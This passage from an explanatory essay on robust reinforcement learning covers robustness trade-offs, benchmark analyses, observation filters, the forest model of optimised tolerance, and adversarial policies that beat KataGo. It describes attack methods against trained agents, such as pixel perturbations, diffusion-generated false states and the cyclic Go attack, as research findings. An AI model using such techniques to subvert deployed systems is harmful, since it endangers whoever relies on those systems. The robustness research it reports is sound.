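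Atari also suits the assumption unusually well. Moving a ball by one pixel changes the brightness of some pixels by much more than 1/255, so an attack of that size cannot make one game position look exactly like another. For the version of CAR-DQN that scored 49,500, Li and colleagues estimated the share of frames in which they could guarantee that no allowed attack would change the preferred action. It ranged from 95% in RoadRunner to 98% in Pong and Freeway. These figures describe the trained network's choices, rather than the optimal ones. A robot's sensor errors may also be large enough to make different situations look the same.

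### How far the comparison with image classifiers goes

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Tiny changes to the pixels can make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture, and training against such changes often lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The argument about the optimum also applies to classifiers. If a small change never alters a picture's correct label, a perfect classifier is also perfectly robust to such changes, so any loss of accuracy comes from imperfect learning.

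The analogy no longer holds when the environment's dynamics change. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels are altered, but ice on the road can change which driving action is best. In the two-action example, an agent that knows every probability exactly still has to give up 1 in reward in the nominal environment to be ready for a failure probability of 0.4, so more data or computing power would not remove the loss.

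An agent's actions also affect the data it learns from. A wrong action changes the states it reaches afterwards, whereas a classifier's mistake doesn't affect the next image. Disturbing an agent during training can therefore lead it to experiences that ordinary training would miss.

### Why a measured price can be negative

Researchers compare trained policies, which usually fall short of the optimum. If J* is the best possible nominal return, then

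measured price = (J* − robust policy's return) − (J* − standard policy's return)

The measured price is negative whenever standard training falls further short of J* than robust training does.

Poor exploration can cause this. Suppose an agent tries each of the two actions once and then repeats whichever gave more reward. One agent in ten sees the risky action fail and settles for the safe one, so these agents average 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.9. A disturbance in training that makes the agents keep trying both actions would raise the average to 9, a measured gain of 0.1. Disturbances can also regularise a network by stopping it from relying on details that happen to fit its training episodes.

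*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), which extends Li and colleagues' argument to PPO, reports a similar sign of imperfect training. With one setting of a training coefficient, an agent scored 3,649 without an attack, 650 under the strongest of six attacks and 3,947 under one of the others. False readings cannot raise the expected return of an optimal policy, so unless the increase from 3,649 to 3,947 was due to chance, the agent's policy was not optimal even without an attack.

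To see whether disturbances during training could help, Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with random noise added to the rewards, using a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, and then tested the policies without noise. They concluded that such training may improve the score in an undisturbed test. The noise had a mean of zero, so it did not change any policy's expected return or which policy was best. Any real improvement must therefore have come from the learning process.

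Their other evidence is mixed. PCRPO, a method that learns under safety limits, performed better on Walker2d with noise in its actions or safety feedback than without noise. But the noise was also present during the test, so this result does not show how an agent trained with noise performs without it. When the noise affected PCRPO's observations, its reward fell. SAC also did worse under disturbance on HalfCheetah.

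### A small price in a game with four agents

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, measured how the price changes with the training radius. In their game, four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. The group then falls into a trap with probability

(0.6 + shift) × share of agents that chose the risky action

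If the group avoids the trap, a larger share of risky choices raises the average reward. The shift is 0 in the nominal environment. The ordinary agents trained with a radius of 0. The robust agents used the same type of network but planned for a total-variation set of the stated radius. None of the agents learned during the test.

The first two columns of results give average returns over three seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed. The other columns are calculated from those averages.

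| Training radius | Return, no shift | Return, shift of 0.4 | Price | Gain | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0.037 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 | 0.017 | 0.177 | 8.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 | 0.028 | 0.217 | 11.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.225 | 11.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 | 0.032 | 0.220 | 12.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 | 0.030 | 0.222 | 11.9% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first small step away from pure reward maximisation. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers return by a further 0.011 without the shift and raises it by a further 0.040 with the shift, so it improves expected return only if the probability of the shift is above about 22%. At a probability of 15%, the agents with a radius of 0.1 have the highest expected return in the table. Beyond 0.2, the differences are too small to rank the settings.

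The rules of the game help explain these numbers. Suppose a trap pays nothing and the average reward after avoiding it equals the share of agents that took the risk. If all four agents take the risky action, they average 0.40 without a shift and 0 with a shift of 0.4. If two do, the averages are 0.35 and 0.25, close to those of the robust agents. If three do, they are 0.41 and 0.19. On these assumptions, three risk-takers would do better than four with or without the shift, so agents could gain some robustness and some nominal return at once.

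The reward lost without a shift is much less certain than the reward gained under one. The ordinary agents' nominal return of 0.366 has a reported spread of ±0.444, far larger than any of the losses. In a separate run with 200 test episodes per seed, Ghosh and colleagues compared the ordinary agents with those trained at a radius of 0.3. The ordinary agents scored 0.392 without a shift and 0.063 with it, while the robust agents scored 0.338 and 0.277. In that run, robust training breaks even when the chance of a shift is about 20%, compared with 11.8% in the table. Ghosh and colleagues describe the study as a controlled check of their method rather than a broad benchmark.

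### The cost in data

Robustness may also require more training data. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many samples a learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible, if it can sample transitions from any state and action in a simulator of the nominal environment. The number depends on how the designer measures the radius ρ. In the table, S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and the formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

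| Goal | Samples needed | Relative to standard learning at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Robust, total variation | SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, ρ) ε²) | 1/10 at ρ = 0.1 |
| Robust, chi-squared, ρ near 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100 |

Learning under total variation therefore never needs more samples than standard learning, up to the omitted factors, and it needs fewer when ρ exceeds 1 − γ. Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better than this bound.

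The saving arises because a total-variation adversary makes the distant future matter less. At every step, it can move probability ρ to the worst state. Let D be the gap between the highest and lowest worst-case values of any two states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best state can be ahead by at most 1 from the current reward, plus γ times the part of the future gap that survives the adversary's move:

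D ≤ 1 + γ(1 − ρ)D, so D ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ))

At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the gap between the highest and lowest values is at most about 9, compared with up to 100 without an adversary. When the values are closer together, sampling errors in the transition probabilities matter less, so the learner has an easier target and needs fewer samples. The guarantee covers only worst-case return, so the policy may still give up nominal return.

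Under the chi-squared distance, the worst case depends heavily on rare events. If a disaster has a nominal probability q, the adversary can raise it to

q + √(ρq(1 − q))

With ρ = 1, a disaster with a nominal chance of 0.01% has a worst-case chance of 1.01%, and one with a nominal chance of 0.02% has a worst-case chance of 1.43%. The learner therefore has to estimate a tiny probability accurately, which takes many thousands of samples. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, the worst-case chances would be 10.01% and 10.02%, so the learner barely needs to distinguish the two disasters.

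For other chi-squared radii, the exact number of samples required is unknown. Shi and colleagues' method needs at most on the order of SA(1 + ρ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples. The proven minimum is lower over much of the range, but it still grows without limit as the radius increases. Chi and colleagues list tight bounds for broader families of uncertainty sets as an open problem.

An agent that learns by acting cannot draw samples of rare states from a simulator. Ghosh and colleagues restrict their uncertainty sets to outcomes that can occur in the nominal environment, because the agent could never observe any others. They warn that without this restriction, the cumulative regret during learning can be exponential. Even with it, rare events remain a problem. For games with a limited number of states and H steps, they cite an earlier method for KL sets whose sample bound is proportional to e^(2H²)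 divided by the smallest nominal transition probability. This is only an upper limit on the number of samples the method needs, but even for five steps the exponential factor exceeds 10²¹.

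## When do robust policies beat reward-maximising ones in tests?

Researchers who propose a robust method usually choose the tasks, the shifts and the comparison methods for its first tests. A shared benchmark removes most of that choice. Chen and colleagues' RobustRLlib library includes 17 robust algorithms, while none of the six related benchmarks they list evaluates more than four.

Its main comparison sets 14 robust methods against six standard ones. The tasks include simulated robots that run and hop, robot arms and hands, mazes, a racing car and a lunar lander. Half of the 220 altered settings are for online methods, which learn by interacting with the environment, and half are for offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. The researchers train a separate agent for each method and task, then keep its policy fixed while testing it in that task's altered settings. On the three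 running and hopping robots, for example, they change gravity, the body or the strength of the motors by 10% at the mildest of four levels and by 40% at the strongest. They convert returns to a common score, where 0 is usually the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of an expert or another strong reference policy. On the Hopper, one point equals about 33 units of return.

The robust group scored higher on average at every level of shift, by 10.3 points under the mildest shifts and 5.1 under the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew.

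### A lead that halves

The robust group's lead halved between the mildest and strongest shifts. If robust training mainly protected agents from shifts, the lead should have grown as the standard agents began to fail. Suppose the standard group scores 60 at the mildest level, the robust group scores 70.3, and both lose half their score by the strongest level. They end at about 30 and 35.2, and the lead is 5.2, almost exactly as measured. In that case, the robust group would contain better agents, but they would not be more robust in proportion to their score.

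The same figures could reflect a real advantage that disappears once the shifts are severe enough to defeat every method. Scores from the nominal setting, which has no shift, would help distinguish the two explanations, because a 10-point lead there would point to better agents. Chen and colleagues tested every policy in that setting but published the results only as charts. The benchmark therefore provides no usable figure for how much reward robust policies give up when there is no shift, or for how likely a shift must be for them to break even.

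The four levels also mean different things in different tasks. They are based on arithmetic distance from the nominal value, so for one robot arm, doubling the motors' strength counts as a stronger shift than cutting it to a tenth.

### Each method against its own base learner

The two groups also differ in how their methods learn. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online, compared with two of the six standard ones. The rest learn offline, on partly different tasks. If online methods scored 20 points higher than offline ones, this imbalance alone would give the robust group a lead of about 1.9 points.

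A robust method's score also depends on the base learner it extends. Several of the offline robust methods extend IQL (implicit Q-learning), which avoids estimating the value of actions that are missing from the data. If IQL is better than the other standard methods, anything built on it will look robust when compared with their average. Subtracting the score of each method's own base learner under the same conditions is fairer, because most of what remains is the effect of the added mechanism. The table gives both comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

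| Family | What it changes | Gain over own base learner | Gain over the average standard method | Methods with a matched base learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, learner-centric | The observations or experience the agent learns from | +5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | +9.5 [7.2, 11.8] | 3 |
| Online, environment-centric | The simulator's physics or the forces on the robot | +6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | +9.6 [7.3, 11.8] | 2 |
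| Offline, learner-centric | The value estimates or policy updates | +3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | +2.9 [1.3, 4.4] | 1 |
| Offline, data-centric | The dataset | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | +7.6 [4.2, 11.1] | 1 |
| Offline, generative | The predicted futures the agent trains on | +2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | +9.8 [7.9, 11.7] | 3 |

Both online families keep a clear gain over their base learners. For the data-centric and generative families, the interval for that gain includes zero, so the benchmark does not show that their mechanisms help. The generative family has the largest gain of the five over the average standard method, at 9.8 points, but all three of its members extend IQL, which already beats that average by about 7.3 points.

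The 3.8-point gain for offline learner-centric methods comes from one method, a version of ATLA built on IQL. The other two, RFQI and RORL (which smooths the policy and its value estimates around recorded states), have no matched base learner in the benchmark. The three methods average only 2.9 points above the average standard method. If IQL is 7.3 points above that average and the ATLA version is another 3.8 points higher, RFQI and RORL must average about one point below it.

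Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why offline gains are smaller. A fixed dataset may contain few examples of the test conditions, and offline learners are already cautious about unfamiliar actions.

### What the paired comparison leaves uneven

Two of the three matched methods in the online learner-centric family are ATLA and ATLA-SA, which adds SA-PPO's smoothness penalty to ATLA. Both train for about 5 million steps, while PPO, their base learner, trains for 2 million. These budgets match those in earlier work on ATLA, but they make the comparison uneven. PPO made useful progress between 1 and 2 million steps and might have improved further with another 3 million.

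ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which PPO lacks. Memory could help an agent notice that its motors have weakened and adjust. ATLA's learning rates also vary by task, while PPO uses one rate for all of them, so some of the gain may come from tuning. Training PPO for 5 million steps with the same memory and equally careful tuning would show how much of the 5.5 points comes from the adversary.

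The two matched methods in the environment-centric family are RARL with PPO and domain randomisation with SAC (DR-SAC). On the running and hopping robots, DR-SAC trains with gravity, body and motor strength each varying by up to 10%. The mildest test level is a change of exactly 10%, which is at the edge of DR-SAC's training range but absent from plain SAC's training. Domain randomisation is meant to work this way, and the comparison is fair for a designer who knows what will vary, but it is less informative about shifts that nobody foresaw.

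The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty because they come from resampling the five training seeds. They capture random variation in training, but not how much the results depend on the choice of tasks or methods. Where a family has only one or two matched members, replacing one could change the family's result completely.

Almost all of the 220 settings change the physics, such as gravity, friction, motor strength or wind, and the rest use adversarial actions in the mazes. None involves false observations, which ATLA is designed to resist, so ATLA's gain in this comparison is either a side effect of robust training or a result of the extra training steps.

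Smaller experiments can control some of these differences. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every agent trained for 1.5 million steps in simulators with fixed physics. The paper's new method, which extends PolyGRAD, trains agents on difficult trajectories from a generative model. These agents handled large changes in physics better than agents trained with PolyGRAD, and neither varied physics nor longer training can explain that result.

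### Choosing a method by its target

Chen and colleagues tested whether methods aimed at a particular kind of shift do best under that shift. They tested the Hopper separately with false observations, altered actions, changed dynamics and delays. DR-SAC, which targets dynamics, did best under both changed dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which targets observations, did best under both false observations and altered actions. Among offline methods, the best performer varied with the kind of shift.

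The kind of disturbance a method is meant to handle gives some indication of how it will perform in tests. When the physics changed, methods that train on varied or generated dynamics were the strongest in their online and offline groups. But DR-SAC also coped with delays and ATLA-SA with altered actions, which we could not have predicted from their declared targets.

The comparison behind ATLA-SA's lead under false observations may also be unfair. Two of the five false-observation disturbances are adversarial attacks that, according to the benchmark's description, work only on policies without memory. ATLA-SA has memory, so it is unclear whether it faced the same attacks as the other methods.

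Rankings change in simpler settings too. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) compared three standard learners in grid worlds: DQN, PPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. Their ranking depended on which part of the interaction changed, and none was best throughout. The researchers argue that a claim of robustness should specify which component changed and whether it changed before or during deployment. None of the published studies they selected as examples had tested a change in how the agent observes the world or in how its actions are carried out.

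### Which shifts do the most damage?

Real systems often face several shifts at once. Chen and colleagues combined shifts from earlier robotics projects and applied them to ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline robust methods in their tests. For the Hopper, they changed friction, mass and motor strength, and added occasional pushes, motor noise and a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds. For a robot arm that pushes an object, they changed the physics, added sensor noise, made the timing irregular and moved the goal by 25 centimetres.

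Changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. The delay alone cut the Hopper's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes a balancing robot fall rather than just slow down. Moving the goal cut the arm's score by about a quarter. Each full combination of changes lowered scores more than any single change in it, and both methods scored less than half of what they had in the nominal environment.

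These rankings depend on the size of each disturbance. The arm's links could weigh from 0.03 to 32 times their nominal mass, and the damping in its joints could increase 1,800-fold, so changes in dynamics unsurprisingly caused the most harm. The test also included no standard policies, so although it shows that the best robust methods fail under combined shifts, it doesn't show whether they fail less than their base learners would.

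Another test used π₀.₅, a model that converts camera images and instructions into robot movements. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of inserting a battery into a computer mouse, it retained 95% of its nominal performance under the strongest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but reduced performance by almost nothing. The size of a change to an image is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance will drop, even though many robust methods use that size to define their uncertainty set.

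### Opening a drawer without straining the arm

A policy can score well under changed conditions and still have a serious fault that the score doesn't measure. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a robot arm has to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. The benchmark separately measures how much the arm strains against its joint limits and sets a fixed maximum for each episode. The test used 14 conditions outside the training range, such as a much heavier cabinet, a stiffer arm or a longer delay.

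PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR, which trains on both the reward and the safety cost, each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. But SPiDR stayed within the safety budget in 84% of episodes, while PPO did so in 0%.

This comparison is cleaner than the main one because both methods extend PPO and trained on the same number of interactions. The results probably differ because only SPiDR's objective included the joint limits. Domain randomisation made the agent good at opening drawers under many conditions but gave it no incentive to open them gently. SPiDR also adds a penalty where simulators with different physics predict different next states, so the agent is more careful when safety is less certain. This caution did not visibly reduce success, although one episode in six still exceeded the budget.

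### Defences that do more harm than the attack

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and filter its observations while it runs. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested such filters on DQN, PPO and SAC agents in two tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway. It compared 192 combinations of agent, attack and filter, including cases with no attack or no filter. Each combination covered five attack strengths, with 120 episodes per strength.

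The attacks falsify the observation in the direction that most disturbs the policy. FGSM does this in one step and PGD in several smaller ones. Each score in the table is an agent's average over the attack strengths, divided by its score without an attack or a filter. A score of 1 means the agent lost no return, and a negative score means its return fell below zero.

| Agent and attack | No filter | Average of the last 3 readings | Rounding | Clipping outliers | Attack detector |
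|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

The worst attack on a lander without the attack detector cut its score by 41%. Adding the detector, which replaces suspicious readings with the last one it accepted, turned the DQN lander's positive score into a negative score twice as large. That score was almost the same under all three attacks tested, between −2.018 and −2.027, which suggests that the detector caused nearly all of the damage. A lander that acts on old readings while falling will probably crash.

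Averaging the last three readings recovered some of what the SAC lander had lost. Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong, but it cut the score of their SAC highway agent nearly in half, although the attacks had hardly affected that agent. Averaging may have hurt because an average of recent readings reflects where the other cars were a moment ago.

Two other results probably don't show robustness, although they look as if they do. The PPO lander scored 1.43 under PGD without a filter, so the attack appeared to help it. That agent was weak to begin with, and Mohan and colleagues think the attack occasionally acted as useful noise. In the published results, PPO on the highway scored 1.000 under every attack with every filter, which may mean that the policy hardly uses its observations.

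All the study's agents were trained for reward alone, so it tests filters rather than robust training and provides limited evidence about robust policies. Each agent also appears to come from a single training run, with the seeds varying only the test episodes, so the results may not hold for other runs of the same algorithm.

### Resistant to tiny changes, fragile to ordinary ones

Robust training can make a policy worse under some shifts. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared standard Atari agents with agents trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to each pixel. The standard agents used Double DQN. The robust ones used either SA-DDQN, which adds a penalty when a small change to the image could alter the preferred action, or RADIAL, which uses calculated upper and lower limits on the action values. SA-DDQN extends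 Double DQN, so the standard agents are a suitable baseline for it.

Korkmaz then altered the images in more ordinary ways, such as changing the brightness or contrast, blurring them, rotating them slightly and adding compression artefacts. Harm is the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the lowest score the game allows.

Results were mixed for settings that already defeated the standard agents. In the games BankHeist and Pong, most changes caused harm close to 1 for every kind of agent, which leaves little room for a difference. The exception was blur in BankHeist, which caused harm of 0.003 for the robustly trained SA-DDQN, compared with 0.983 for the standard agent and 0.985 for RADIAL, which was also robustly trained.

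The stronger evidence comes from varying the size of each change. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 units, the adversarially trained policy collapsed almost completely, while the standard policy was barely affected. The standard policy also coped better with rotation, compression and changes in contrast over a wide range of settings.

A brightness change of 3.1 units shifts every pixel by about three times the limit Li and colleagues used for their Atari attacks, which was 1 unit out of 255. If the agents here trained with a similar limit, the change was well outside their uncertainty set, and the training did not guarantee performance under it. Surprisingly, training against small changes made the policy worse than no robust training, so the robustness gain, as defined earlier, was negative.

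Korkmaz suggests an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial attacks mostly add fine detail. An agent trained to ignore fine detail may depend more on the broad pattern, and changing the brightness alters that pattern. This would also explain why blur, which removes fine detail, harmed SA-DDQN so little in BankHeist, but not why RADIAL failed there.

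*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the conclusion that this kind of training limits generalisation, but it cites the 2023 experiments and so adds no independent support. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, agree that tests that only limit pixel changes are too narrow, and they credit Korkmaz with the only earlier study to point this out for reinforcement learning. But they object that rotating or shifting an image rarely changes anything that matters to the decision. A diffusion model, which can reconstruct a clean image from a damaged one, can often undo such changes, and a person would notice many of the rest.

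This objection is about how easily a designer can defend against natural changes. Even if it is right, the adversarially trained agents still did worse than the standard ones when no such defence was in place.

Sun and colleagues also show that tests limited to small pixel changes can make defences look stronger than they are. Their attack generates realistic images with different content, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. It broke every defence they tested and cut rewards by more than half in several environments. The attacker in these tests is powerful because it knows the true state, the policy and the defence. But an image of an empty crossing is ordinary, so an agent that relies on it alone cannot tell that it should brake. Smoothing would not help, because the true and false scenes call for different actions.

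### When the robust policy wins, ties or loses

A robust policy beats a reward-maximising one only when the environment shifts too far for the reward-maximising policy to handle but not too far for the robust one. In Eysenbach and Levine's test with a peg and a hole, this happened only when the hole moved by between 1 and 2 centimetres, where the robust (maximum-entropy) policy succeeded in 95% of trials. Both policies succeeded with smaller movements and failed with larger ones.

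The average gain across test settings depends on how many of them fall inside that window. If a benchmark moved the hole by 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres, the average gain would be about 24 percentage points. If it used 0.5, 1, 3 and 4 centimetres, the same two policies would show an average gain of zero.

Robust policies are most likely to beat standard ones when they were trained on the same kind of shift and the shift is too large for the standard policy to handle. The 6.6-point gain for environment-centric methods fits this pattern. So do Kim and Sreenath's walking-robot tests, in which RAPO and PPO performed similarly inside the training range and only PPO collapsed outside it.

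Robust and reward-maximising policies tie on both sides of the window. They also often tie when an agent learns from fixed data, because the data may contain little experience that the robust mechanism can use. Policies that tie in return can still differ greatly in safety, as with the drawer.

Robust policies lose for several reasons. The defence may protect against the wrong kind of change, as with brightness in Atari, or interfere with normal operation, as with the attack detector on the lander. Planning for too large a radius can also prevent the agent from learning the task, as happened with the large fixed radius that Satheesh and colleagues used on Hopper.

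The importance of each of these outcomes depends on how often the shift occurs in practice, which a benchmark cannot show. RobustRLlib averages its four levels with equal weight, although a 10% change in gravity or motor strength is presumably more common than a 40% change. A designer would need to weight each setting by its probability, and for many systems the most probable setting is the nominal one, for which the benchmark reports no scores.

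## Does robustness help when new situations keep coming?

Robust training protects against particular shifts, but an open-ended environment will produce some that the designer didn't expect. Preparing for the expected shifts could even make the others more harmful.

Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that this happens often in engineering and biology. Doyle is the control theorist whose 1978 counterexample showed that an optimal controller can have almost no margin for error. Their argument starts from a model of a forest.

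### A forest planted for the expected fires

A forester plants trees on a grid. A single spark then lands somewhere, with known probabilities for each place, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The forester wants to maximise

yield = share of the grid planted − average share burnt

Random planting works only up to a critical density. Above that density, most of the trees belong to one connected cluster, which a single spark can destroy. A forester who chooses where each tree goes can plant much more densely by leaving strips empty as firebreaks. On a 32 × 32 grid, Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, placing each where it raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9.

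The best design puts most of its firebreaks where sparks are common. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive the ideal size of the patches between them. Where the probability density of sparks is p, patches of size s lose p × s to fire on average. Their firebreaks cost 2c/√s, where c depends on the width of a firebreak, because small patches have more border for their area. The total is smallest when

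s = (c/p)^(2/3)

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches should therefore be 100 times as large.

Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 sparks land in the western half of a forest. If each western patch covers 0.1% of the forest, each eastern patch should cover about 10%, and the average fire burns 0.11% of the forest. If sparks start landing evenly across both halves, the average loss rises to 5.05%. With equal patches and the same total length of firebreak, the average loss would be 0.33% in either case. Equal patches therefore lose 0.22 percentage points more if the sparks don't change and 4.72 points less if they do, so they are the better choice if the chance of such a change is above about 4.5%.

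Carlson and Doyle call the tuned design "highly optimised tolerance". It has a high yield and copes well with the expected sparks, but it is very sensitive to flaws and unplanned changes. One stray tree in a firebreak lets the fire through, whereas one more tree in a randomly planted forest makes little difference. If sparks fall evenly across a forest designed for a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, large fires become more common than small ones.

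The forester can give up some yield to reduce this fragility. Newman and colleagues gave the forester a risk-averse objective, in which the penalty for a fire grows faster than its size. On a 128 × 128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with strong risk aversion, while very large fires became much rarer. They conjecture that the smaller patches would also limit the damage from faulty firebreaks or a change in where sparks land, but they did not test this. They also warn that the loss of yield could be larger in other versions of the model.

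### Is a trained policy like the forest?

Training also tunes a policy to the situations it meets most often. As with DQN, its average error can be small even when its errors in rare situations are large. Similarly, the forester's average loss is small despite the large patches where sparks are rare. Training can also leave agents more vulnerable to a different kind of change. Korkmaz's Atari agents, trained against tiny pixel changes, did worse than standard agents when the brightness changed.

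The forest has a built-in trade-off, however, because a strip of land can either grow trees or serve as a firebreak. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar conflict in networks with linear dynamics, which cannot maximize both their robustness to changes in their connections and their efficiency in responding to signals. A neural network's policy is not linear, and its robustness need not compete with its performance for the same resource. For instance, Li and colleagues' CAR-DQN outscored a standard agent in the game RoadRunner both with and without an attack.

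Carlson and Doyle say that their model does not realistically represent any specific system. For policies, it is best treated as a prediction to test, namely that a highly tuned policy should be hard to beat in the usual ways but easy to beat in some unusual way. The board game Go is a good place to test this because its rules never change, so anything new has to come from the opponent.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

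In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by using a neural network and searching through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

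In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. With this patch, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the adversary. The patch may have weakened KataGo slightly, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search.

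Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and this produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The table shows how this "cyclic" adversary performed against the unpatched program.

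| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped, but not nearly enough. The last row is based on only 50 games, though, so the true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

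The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness, as the forest model would predict. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the team exploited the same weakness without computer help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

The forest model's trade-off does not carry over to Go, though. In a two-player game where one side's win is the other's loss, perfect play guarantees the best worst-case result and leaves no weakness to exploit. KataGo could therefore have become strong without becoming fragile. Its weakness came from a mistaken way of judging rings of stones that it learned in training.

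### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate then fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a later network that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, after which it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

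*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence on newer networks, which had more than twice as much training on such positions, along with two other defences. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns training for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. For the other, the researchers trained a program with a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, while the new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

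They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
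| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Only the "gift" attack used a new idea. It induces KataGo to give away two stones, then uses a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. The other attacks were variations on the ring that look almost the same to a person and are no harder to defend against. The defended programs had learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

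The defences helped somewhat. KataGo's May 2024 network lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits, while the undefended version had lost 82% even with about 15 times as much search. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not improve its results. Robustness can therefore make new attacks harder without preventing them.

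Known attacks were easier to defend against. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, and each defender kept beating all the earlier attackers. This suggests that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But an attacker needs to find only one attack missing from the collection. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the defender, and the gift attacker used about 6%.

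It is still unclear why the weakness persists. The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against itself. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide evidence that self-play is not the whole explanation, because the weakness also appeared in networks they trained on a million games between strong human players. Against the cyclic adversary, their convolutional network had an "attack probability" of 70.44%, compared with 23.91% for a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both figures come from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, so they measure resistance only to an existing attack, which the earlier defences had also achieved.

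According to the log of KataGo's public training run, the project began switching its practice games to transformer networks in August 2026, and the new networks are stronger and more efficient. The log's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so we can't tell from them whether a newly trained attacker would still win.

### Strength is a poor guide to weakness

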